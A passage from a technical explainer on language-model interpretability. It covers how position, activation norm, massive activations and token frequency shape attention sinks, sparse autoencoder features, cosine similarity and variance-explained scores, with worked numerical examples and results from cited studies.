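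OPT adds position embeddings to its input, and these neurons could simply be passing that information along. To test this, Voita and colleagues trained the smallest model with and without the embeddings. The version without them still developed strongly positional neurons, but no oscillating ones. In the version with them, oscillating neurons were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000, so training must help produce them. The analysis only looks at when neurons are active, so it can't show that predictions would suffer without them, though it is reasonable to guess that the model uses them.

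Positional SAE features are even weaker evidence. An SAE trained on the vector that enters GPT-2's first layer has about 50 positional features out of 24,576. Most respond to a range of neighbouring positions, because adjacent position embeddings are very similar. No layer has computed anything at this point, so these features come from the position embeddings.

Position can disrupt other features. One SAE was trained on texts of at most 128 tokens and breaks down beyond that length. Features for early positions become active again at late ones, and a feature for the arrow "->" responds to the word fragment "leep". Position alone makes the arrow label, which is accurate for short texts, wrong for longer ones. SAEs trained on Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, don't seem to have this problem.

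### Norm as a control on confidence

No block receives the norm of the residual stream directly, but a model can use it through the final normalisation before the output. Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons, named in earlier work, which have large output weights but barely change any logit directly. In GPT-2, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions, out of 768, that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. This lengthens the vector without favouring any token, so the final normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector and moves all the logits closer together.

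Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the norm, the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The model's first choice stays the same, but the model is less confident in it.

The test resembles the one for frequency. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, first letting the scale of the final normalisation adjust and then holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two versions had about the same effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect. One of these neurons is especially active when a passage repeats in GPT-2's input and the model can copy the continuation. Capping the neuron at its level from the passage's first occurrence reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so it normally lowers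 the model's confidence.

This is good evidence that a model uses norm in its computation. A researcher who looked only at each neuron's direct contribution to the logits would conclude that entropy neurons do almost nothing.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

The largest norms in a network serve a different function, similar to that of a fixed bias. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that two entries of the first token's activation in Llama 2 13B reach about −1,280 and −790, while a typical entry has a magnitude of 0.4. The two values vary by only about 1% across 100 texts. Setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, but setting them to their average values left it at 4.88. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The model therefore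 depends on these two values but makes almost no use of their variation.

The bias begins in an early feed-forward block. The block multiplies two linear readings of its input together, so for inputs in the right direction, the output grows roughly with the square of the input's size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived that direction by assuming that the block's nonlinearity leaves its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this assumption roughly holds in only one of six models. They trace the effect to a single entry of the block's input. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, entry 894 is 8.8 for the first token, and every other entry is below 2 in absolute value. When they gave the block random vectors, massive activations appeared if they swapped the largest value into entry 894, but not if they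 swapped it into other entries.

Later blocks add little to the affected entries, so the massive values persist until a block near the end of the network cancels them. Each attention block receives a normalised copy of the vector. Llama 2 13B has 5,120 dimensions, so normalising (leaving out learned scaling) turns the two massive entries into about −61 and −38, and an entry of 0.4 into 0.02. This removes almost everything specific to the token and leaves nearly the same vector in every text.

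The key that a head computes from this vector is therefore nearly constant too. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match this key better than they match ordinary keys, so those tokens attend mostly to the first token whatever the text is about. Researchers call this an attention sink. The first token's value is also nearly constant, so the head adds almost the same vector to every token. Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, and a sink can take up that weight when no earlier token is relevant.

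Full stops and newlines can become sinks in a similar way, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. In Mixtral, "and" and "of" also have massive activations. These are among the most common words in English, so norm and frequency can be hard to separate.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, which gave each head a bias that didn't depend on any token. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. This supports the idea that models normally use massive activations to create such a bias.

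Sinks seem to depend on massive activations in some models but not in others. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three most affected dimensions at a fixed value throughout the network. In Llama-3-8B, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%. In GPT-2 it stayed at about 55%, and in Pythia-410M it rose from 64% to 71%. The loss still more than doubled in all three models, while holding random dimensions fixed had very little effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia, these dimensions must therefore do something important other than maintain the sinks. Li used only eight texts, but the differences are very large.

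Retraining separates massive activations from attention sinks more clearly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. Adding a second normalisation at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7% on a standard measure. Perplexity improved slightly. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) also questions whether massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that both limit how much information tokens exchange.

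The exact form of the bias may not be ideal, even in a finished model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that making the first token's activation less rigid improves performance on instruction following and mathematics.

Whether removing norm discards part of the explanation depends on whether we are explaining how the model works or what it represents about the text. Deleting massive activations can break a model, but replacing them with a constant loses almost no information about the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2026) proves that massive activations necessarily compress a model's representations, which affects how researchers score SAEs.

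### Features that are active much of the time

SAE features are supposed to be rarely active, but some are active on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that most of these dense features reflect something in the language model, though researchers have often treated them as faults in SAE training.

They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE developed far fewer dense features, although they should have reappeared if they were a fault of training. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the dense features did reappear. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

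Dense features also tend to come in opposed pairs. A feature's coefficient can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues score each feature i by comparing it with every other feature j:

s_i = max over j of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

Here e and d are a feature's encoder and decoder directions. For a perfectly opposed pair, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical features would also score 1, but the team looked for such pairs and found none. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9.

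The retraining test shows that the density comes from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses it, because a signal that the layers merely pass along would give the same result. The case for use depends on what the features do, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues describe six classes:

| Class | What the features follow | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with distance above 0.4 in size |
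| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Steering changes what the model writes |
| Nullspace | Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores | Removing some of them changes the entropy of predictions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens a feature most affects share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | AUROC of about 0.8 in early layers |
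| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 for one opposed pair |

The nullspace result agrees with the work on entropy neurons. Removing the most influential pair changes the entropy of Gemma's predictions, but much less when the normalisation scale is held fixed. The evidence for the position features is only correlational. Features that track sentences and paragraphs occur mostly before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the network.

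Frequency could explain the meaningful-word class more easily than any other. Function words are the most common tokens, so a feature that followed frequency would separate them from meaningful words fairly well. But in a pair of opposite features from layer 2, one responds to meaningful words and the other to function words and proper nouns, many of which are rare. Frequency alone wouldn't group rare proper nouns with function words, though it could still account for part of the 0.8.

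The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, so "features, not bugs" is established for only some dense features.

### Causal effects and semantic labels

Suppose the researcher with a probe for whether a model knows a person removes the probe's direction from the residual stream, and the model's answers about famous people become vague. This shows that the direction affects the output, but it is little evidence that the direction represents whether the model knows a person. If the direction mostly carries token frequency, removing it could shift the predictions between common and rare words, which could make the answers vague even if the model has no signal for knowing a person.

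She could use Stolfo and colleagues' correction. After removing the direction, she would restore the frequency component of the logits and see how much of the effect remained. If nearly all of it vanished, "knows this person" would be a poor description of what she had removed. If most of it remained, she would have ruled out one way frequency could explain the result, though the frequency of the tokens in the name could still affect the result through earlier layers.

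Researchers can correctly identify the quantity a neuron tracks and still mislabel the neuron's effect. The output weights of one token frequency neuron in Pythia-410M suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. A researcher could easily label it as promoting common tokens, because it moves the model's predictions towards the overall token distribution. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model overpredicts common tokens on average, so moving towards their true frequencies means lowering their predicted probabilities.

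The context-binding features are a harder case, because steering with them works but their labels don't generalise across texts. An opposed pair from layer 12 of Gemma seems to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered the model along pairs like this and used another language model to judge which side each continuation resembled. When the judge was given examples from the same text, it rated 2–5% of continuations unclear for the pairs that steered best, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

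The pair may represent whatever topic is current, or some general property that nobody has identified. Either way, steering the model only on the first text would have given a researcher good causal evidence for a casino feature.

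## The case that the summary statistics are at fault

On a third view, the mistake comes when a researcher reduces thousands of activations to a single score. An activation with one enormous component may be necessary for the model to work properly, since models use massive activations as a fixed bias. But several standard scores weight each direction by how large or how variable the activations are along it. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, the score describes little besides that direction.

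### Cosine similarity

Researchers first ran into this with cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two words are to a model. For vectors u and v with d entries,

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term for each dimension. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four models, including GPT-2, BERT and XLNet. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.98, and one dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions contributed 97%. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, no dimension contributed more than about 11%.

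A dimension with a large constant value could raise every similarity without changing which pairs are most alike. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimension and correlated the new similarities with the old ones. The squared correlation was 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT and 0.028 in the last layer of XLNet, so the ranking of pairs had depended almost entirely on one dimension.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose activations have three entries, and the first is usually much larger than the others:

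| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| kitten | (30, 2, 1) |
| cat | (8, 2, 1) |
| tax | (30, −2, −1) |

cos(kitten, cat) = (240 + 4 + 1) / (√905 · √69) ≈ 0.980

cos(kitten, tax) = (900 − 4 − 1) / 905 ≈ 0.989

By cosine, "kitten" is closer to "tax" than to "cat". Without the first entry, the similarities are 1 for "cat" and −1 for "tax".

In the real models, the dominant dimensions respond mostly to full stops and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions, which suggests that cosine gives them far more weight than the model does. This applies only near the output, because deleting massive activations where they first appear can ruin a model.

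The simplest repair is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Earlier researchers had found that cosines in the last layers of these models hardly correlate with human judgements of word similarity, and some concluded that the last layers specialise in the training task and lose general word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardising, the last layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle layers did, so the apparent loss of meaning was an artefact of the cosine score. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions also have very high variance.

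The problem persists in some newer models, but not in most of those that people use to compare texts. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the nine models where a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct labels by an average of 0.055. In the other ten, the average improvement was 0.001. The gain tended to be larger when the top dimension held more of the variance (rank correlation 0.86). When Parupudi removed the dominant directions from the nine models, cosine recovered most of its lost performance. The paper acknowledges that this also removes anything else those directions encode, so the test doesn't cleanly establish cause.

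### Frequency and cosine

Token frequency also distorts cosine similarity. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) measured the smallest sphere containing the BERT activations of ten occurrences of a word, for each of 500 words. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Activations that are more spread out cover a wider range of angles from the origin, so two occurrences of common words can have a low cosine even if people consider them similar.

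Zhou and colleagues converted cosines into predicted human ratings on a ten-point scale and compared them with real ratings. For "alcohol" and "chemistry", which have small spheres, the prediction was 5.8 and the human rating 3.6. For "eliminate" and "out", which have large spheres, the prediction was 0.76 and the human rating 4.4. Among the word pairs that people rated most similar, the error correlated at 0.42 with the radius and only 0.10 to 0.20 with frequency. The names of African countries also had smaller spheres than those of North American and European countries, and BERT distinguished between them less well.

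Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that the effect of frequency remained after they controlled for human ratings of each pair and for the number of meanings, a possible explanation because common words tend to have more. They also compared cosine with human judgments on pairs of sentences containing the same word. For the most common tenth of words, annotators judged that the word had the same meaning in 54% of pairs, while a cutoff on cosine classified 25% that way. A simple correction, adding log frequency to cosine as a predictor of human ratings, raised R² only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

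This is still a fault in how researchers interpret the score, since there may be a good reason for BERT's activations to vary more for common words. But one dominant direction doesn't cause the fault, so deleting that direction may not fix it.

### Scores that keep only the largest directions

Some methods discard low-variance directions before measuring anything. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examines one such method, a score meant to measure how similarly a model represents different languages. The method keeps the principal components that together explain 98% of the variance, fits a distribution to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. A high count is supposed to mean that the languages share a representation.

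In all 21 models with a high score, two components held 98% of the variance, even where the activations had 5,120 dimensions. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. At the high-scoring layers, the probes did no better than chance on the two components but reached 96–99% accuracy on the rest of the activations, which the score discarded. The languages seemed to overlap because the discarded part contained the information that distinguished them.

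The score can also be too low. XGLM, a multilingual model, spreads its variance over thousands of components and scores 0.03, the same as a model trained almost entirely on English. But when Holmström and colleagues trained the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM averaged 55%, compared with 60% for a high-scoring multilingual model and 41% for the English one.

A dominant direction doesn't seem to harm the models. The two families that transferred best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among those with the most concentrated variance. It also doesn't invalidate every use of cosine. The score that best predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.90, is computed from the languages of each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine, using the whole activation. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing two diagnostics with any geometric score,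 the number of components needed for 98% of the variance and the average cosine between random activations.

### Variance explained

Delisle and Tan find the same weakness in FVU, the standard measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, using short Wikipedia passages. In these layers, PC1, the direction along which activations vary most, accounts for between 69% and 99.9% of the variance. This dominance comes from training, since PC1 accounts for over 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M but about 5% or less at every layer in copies of the model with random initial weights.

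FVU divides neatly into a part for PC1 and a part for everything else. Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. Split it into e₁, the part along PC1, and e₂, the part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, ‖e‖² = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖². The total variance V of the activations splits in the same way into V₁ + V₂, and PC1's share is w1 = V₁ / V. Therefore

FVU_total = (mean ‖e₁‖² + mean ‖e₂‖²) / V

= (V₁ / V) · (mean ‖e₁‖² / V₁) + (V₂ / V) · (mean ‖e₂‖² / V₂)

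= w1 · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1) · FVU_content

The content FVU is thus the share of variance outside PC1 that the SAE fails to explain. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of their total error lies along it. Dropping the first term gives

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w1)

The measured ratios agree with this approximation to within 0.2%.

Adding a fourth word, "levy", with the activation (8, −2, −1), to the three-word example shows that a reconstruction can have a good total score and still lose the content. The mean of the four activations is (19, 0, 0), and every word differs from it by 11 in the first entry, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The total variance is 121 + 4 + 1 = 126, and the first entry, which is PC1, holds 121/126, or 96%, of it. A reconstruction that copies the first entry and sets the others to zero turns "cat" and "levy" into the same vector,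 (8, 0, 0). It explains 96% of the variance, but its content FVU is 100%.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w1 is 99.888%, so 1 − w1 is 0.00112 and the ratio is about 890. The total FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. Multiplying the total FVU by 890 gives a content FVU of 0.33.

| Model | PC1's share of variance (%) | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
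| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

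Total FVU even ranks the models in the wrong order, since Qwen has the best total score in the table and the worst content score. Whether 33% is too much depends on what the SAE is for, but a researcher who sees only the 99.96% figure has no reason to consider the question.

An experiment on the image model DINOv2 separates the two scores more directly. PC1 holds 96% of the variance, and SAEs have a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.34. Delisle and Tan added an extra token to the model and moved the output of 50 neurons responsible for the largest activations into it, without retraining. PC1's share fell to 4%. The total FVU rose more than thirtyfold, to 0.41, but the content FVU rose only to 0.43, so most of the apparent drop in quality came from losing a direction that was easy to reconstruct.

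### Why the most important features fail to recur

Researchers also use SAEs to find the features a model depends on most. They set one feature at a time to zero in the reconstruction, measure how much the language model's loss rises, and study the features whose removal raises it most. If these features reflect something in the model, they should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Delisle and Tan count a feature as recurring if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the other run.

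In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features have no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four other models, the most important features also recur less often than features overall. Across all five models, 4–13% of the top 50 recur, while 47–63% of all features do.

The cause is that a TopK SAE has many equally good ways to rebuild PC1. TopK limits how many features can be active on a token (here 64) but puts no cost on the size of their coefficients. Suppose the SAE has to rebuild an activation of length 10 that lies exactly along PC1. One feature pointing along PC1 could do it with a coefficient of 10. So could two features that each lean 60 degrees away from PC1, in opposite directions:

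10 · (0.5, 0.87) + 10 · (0.5, −0.87) = (10, 0)

The first coordinate is PC1, and the second is some direction at right angles to it. The parts along the second direction cancel, so the error is zero in both cases. Any angle short of 90 degrees would work, and the second direction could be any of the hundreds at right angles to PC1. Delisle and Tan prove that, for an activation like this one, infinitely many TopK SAEs achieve zero error, and that the features of two such SAEs can have almost no resemblance to each other. Which solution an SAE finds depends on its random initialization.

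Cancellation also explains the damage from removing one of the two leaning features. The reconstruction becomes (5, −8.7) instead of (10, 0), for a squared error of 100. Three-quarters of this error is in the sideways direction, where the original activation had no component. Removing both features also gives a squared error of 100, but all of it lies along PC1. A feature can therefore look vital because removing it leaves the sideways part of another feature uncancelled.

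Real SAEs use many more than two. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2's SAE lean measurably towards PC1. Delisle and Tan measure this lean as the squared cosine between a feature and PC1. Features with a value below 0.01 recur at the normal rate. Those in an intermediate range, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, almost never recur (0–2.6%). Each SAE has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, but their share of the total ablation damage is up to 66 times their share of active features. Five of the ten SAEs also have one or two features with a squared cosine of at least 0.6, and these recur in every run.

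To test this explanation of the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1 and left its contribution to PC1 in place. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, but only 71% in Llama-3.1-8B, so losing part of PC1 also contributes to the damage in that model.

The strength of the reversal depends on the ablation method. An ablation can replace a feature's value with another of its typical active values, rather than zero, on the tokens where it is active. With this method, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recur, close to the rate after the repairs below, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's do. Zeroing therefore accounts for most of the problem in GPT-2 and much less of it in Pythia-1.4B.

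Position also matters. When Delisle and Tan left the first token's position out of the ranking loss while keeping the same GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top features that recur rose from 5.5% to 70%. A researcher could have fixed most of the ranking by skipping one token per text, without knowing anything about PC1.

### Repairs for the ranking

If the problem is that TopK ignores the size of coefficients, penalizing size should help. In the example, the coefficients of the two leaning features add up to 20, while the single aligned feature's coefficient is only 10. Delisle and Tan added a penalty proportional to the sum of coefficients to the training loss. In GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the content FVU each changed by less than 1%. SAEs that use such a penalty instead of TopK had recurrence rates of 95–100%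 in all eight models tested.

The penalty raised the number of features with a squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.3 from 65 to about 1,300, whereas the example suggests that one aligned feature would replace these leaning ones. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but now they mostly recurred. The penalty seems to make the SAE learn the same combination each time, rather than the simplest one. The matched features also became much more alike outside PC1, where their average cosine rose from 0.17 to 0.83, so a shared lean towards PC1 doesn't fully explain the agreement.

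Delisle and Tan use a more direct repair, which they call bypass. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the language model. This preserves the language model's massive activations without the SAE having to reconstruct them.

Researchers who already have an SAE can keep it unchanged and exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4% of the active features.

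| Model | All features recurring (%) | Top 50 recurring (%) | Top 50 after excluding PC1-aligned features (%) | Top 50 when trained without PC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
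| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Exclusion does about as well as retraining, so there is little reason to retrain just to choose features. The features it promotes matter less individually than the old ones. In GPT-2, removing one of the new top 50 raises the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for one of the old top 50.

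Training the SAE without PC1 also improves its reconstruction. The content FVU falls by 34% in Qwen, but by only 1–5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstruction raises the model's loss 44% less than it does when the SAE is trained with PC1. The bypass SAE stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but reducing its budget to 63 features to compensate keeps over 99% of the improvement in Qwen's content FVU.

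Recurring features are not necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan also tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. With the original ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After excluding PC1-aligned features, they succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was about 65% with either ranking. The new top features were also easier for a language model to explain in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but harder in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's original top features were probably easy to explain because many are active almost only at the start of a text.

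Classifiers built on 20 SAE features were equally accurate with and without bypass, to within one percentage point on average. The features were chosen for how well they predict a label, not for how much damage ablating them does, so they were unlikely to include the ones that rebuild PC1.

### Normalising, whitening and filtering

Researchers often rescale activations before training an SAE, which can shrink a dominant direction without anyone having to identify it. Whitening goes furthest. It expresses each activation in terms of its principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation:

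y_i = v_i · (x − μ) / √λ_i

where μ is the mean activation, v_i is the i-th principal direction and λ_i the variance along it. Afterwards every direction has a variance of 1, and PC1 counts for no more than any other.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Whitening raised the accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept by about 7%, from 0.754 to 0.809 for TopK SAEs, and lowered explained variance by about 5%. For SAEs with a penalty on coefficients, it also greatly improved scores on two tests of whether features separate related concepts, but TopK SAEs' scores on these tests did not change significantly. If whitening helped mainly by stopping the SAE from rebuilding PC1 in arbitrary ways, we would expect TopK SAEs to improve more on these tests, because that problem affects them and hardly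 affects SAEs with a penalty.

Sarawatula and Klindt treat the fall in variance explained as a drawback of whitening. Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen suggests that this depends on which variance is counted. Whitening lowered the content FVU by 39% but made the total FVU 2.4 times as large. The language model's loss improved along with the content FVU, falling from 2.505 to 2.465 when reconstructions from the whitened SAE replaced those from the standard one. But in GPT-2, whitening improved the content FVU slightly and made the loss slightly worse. Errors along PC1 can evidently raise the loss too, so the content FVU is useful as a second score but can't replace the total FVU.

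Dividing each activation by its norm has a more limited effect. For OpenAI's published GPT-2 SAEs, which were trained on normalised activations, the content FVU is 10.9 times the total FVU when measured on the original activations, but only 1.03 times when measured on the normalised ones. Normalising therefore keeps the reported score from understating the content error. It didn't produce better SAEs in Delisle and Tan's tests. The content FVU was almost unchanged in GPT-2 and rose from 0.32 to 0.47 in Qwen.

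Researchers can also drop activations with extreme norms. Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained this way. In its early and middle layers, the content FVU is 92 to 220 times the total FVU on all tokens, but only about 1.03 times after removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms. But an SAE trained on filtered data can't handle the tokens that were filtered out. When Delisle and Tan filtered GPT-2's training data and then used the SAE on every token, the language model's loss rose to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE.

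### Where the effect is weak or absent

The two Gemma-2 models don't show the reversal. Their most important features recur more often than the rest, and PC1 holds a smaller share of the variance in them than in any of the other eight models. Across all ten, the share of the top 50 features that recur correlates at −0.93 with PC1's share of the variance. The same pattern holds within a model. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recur without any repair.

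The problem has little effect on the total scores of many published SAEs. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU is between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. These ratios reflect how each set handles its data, since the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope evaluations leave out the start-of-text token and the GPT-2 figure uses normalised activations.

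The length of the texts matters just as much. For a published SAE on Pythia-160M, the ratio is 8.1 when the texts have 128 tokens and 1.5 when they have 2,049. Longer texts contain proportionally fewer first tokens, so massive activations make up less of the data. Delisle and Tan's short passages therefore exaggerate the gap compared with the long texts many researchers train SAEs on, at least for models whose massive activations occur mainly at the start of a text.

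For such models, dropping the first token is enough to remove the dominant direction:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens (%) | PC1's share without the first token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without its start-of-text token | 98.2 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 |

Dropping the first token works for Llama only when the text begins with the special token that its tokeniser normally adds. Without that special token, massive activations also appear at later positions. In Qwen and Pythia they appear there either way, so researchers have to check PC1's share of the variance after dropping the first token rather than assume the problem is gone.

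None of the PC1 repairs makes the dictionary as a whole much more stable. With or without PC1 in the training data, only 44–68% of all features recur from one run to the next, and in GPT-2 removing PC1 slightly lowers the rate, from 46.6% to 44.3%. PC1 explains why the top of the importance ranking is unstable, but not why two SAEs trained on the same activations differ in a third to a half of their features.

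## How variance is divided among frequency, norm and position

The total FVU splits exactly into a part for PC1 and a part for everything else, because the two are orthogonal. Frequency, position and norm don't split this way, because norm explains some of the same variance as the other two. First tokens often have very large norms, and rare tokens start out with longer embeddings. Any method for dividing the variance has to assign this overlap, and the choice can greatly change how much variance is credited to each factor.

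### Averaging over texts and positions

Position is the easiest of the three to separate, because a researcher can run many texts of the same length through a model and get one activation for every position in every text. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use this to split each activation into four parts. For text c and position t, at a given layer,

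h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average of all the activations. The positional part, pos(t), is the average activation at position t across all texts, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average activation across all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains of an activation after subtracting μ, pos(t) and ctx(c).

Suppose there are two texts with two positions each, and each activation is a single number:

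| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Text B | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Position average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The positional parts are −2 and 2, the context parts are −3 and 3, and every residual is 1 or −1. The total variance is 14, with 4 from position, 9 from context and 1 from the residual. These variances add up exactly because every text has every position once, so the cross terms cancel. This is a balanced two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA).

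The method assumes that position has the same effect in every text, so any variation in that effect goes into the residual. It also attributes the effect of content to position when that content tends to occur in the same place, as titles do at the start of articles. Such content doesn't seem to be the main source of the positional part, since Song and Zhong found a similar positional pattern when they fed random tokens to the model BLOOM.

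Song and Zhong's decomposition has no term for frequency. When a text has many rare words, the context term captures some of the effect of frequency. The rest goes into the residual, which they say contains information about individual tokens. Norm can't have a term either, because the norm of a sum of vectors is generally not the sum of their norms.

Splitting each activation into a positional part and the rest helps explain attention. A head's score for a pair of tokens is a product of their two activations, so the split divides the score into four products. In GPT-2, Song and Zhong found some heads that attend to neighbouring tokens mainly through the product of the two positional parts, and others that attend to identical tokens through the product of the two non-positional parts.

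The input to GPT-2's first layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so their contributions can be separated without averaging. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* uses the weights to split the attention scores exactly into six terms. One compares the two tokens, one compares their positions, two mix token and position, one depends only on the earlier token, and one depends only on the earlier token's position. However, layer normalisation divides every term by the standard deviation of the summed embeddings, so the scale of each term still depends on both token and position.

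### Why relative size is not a share of variance

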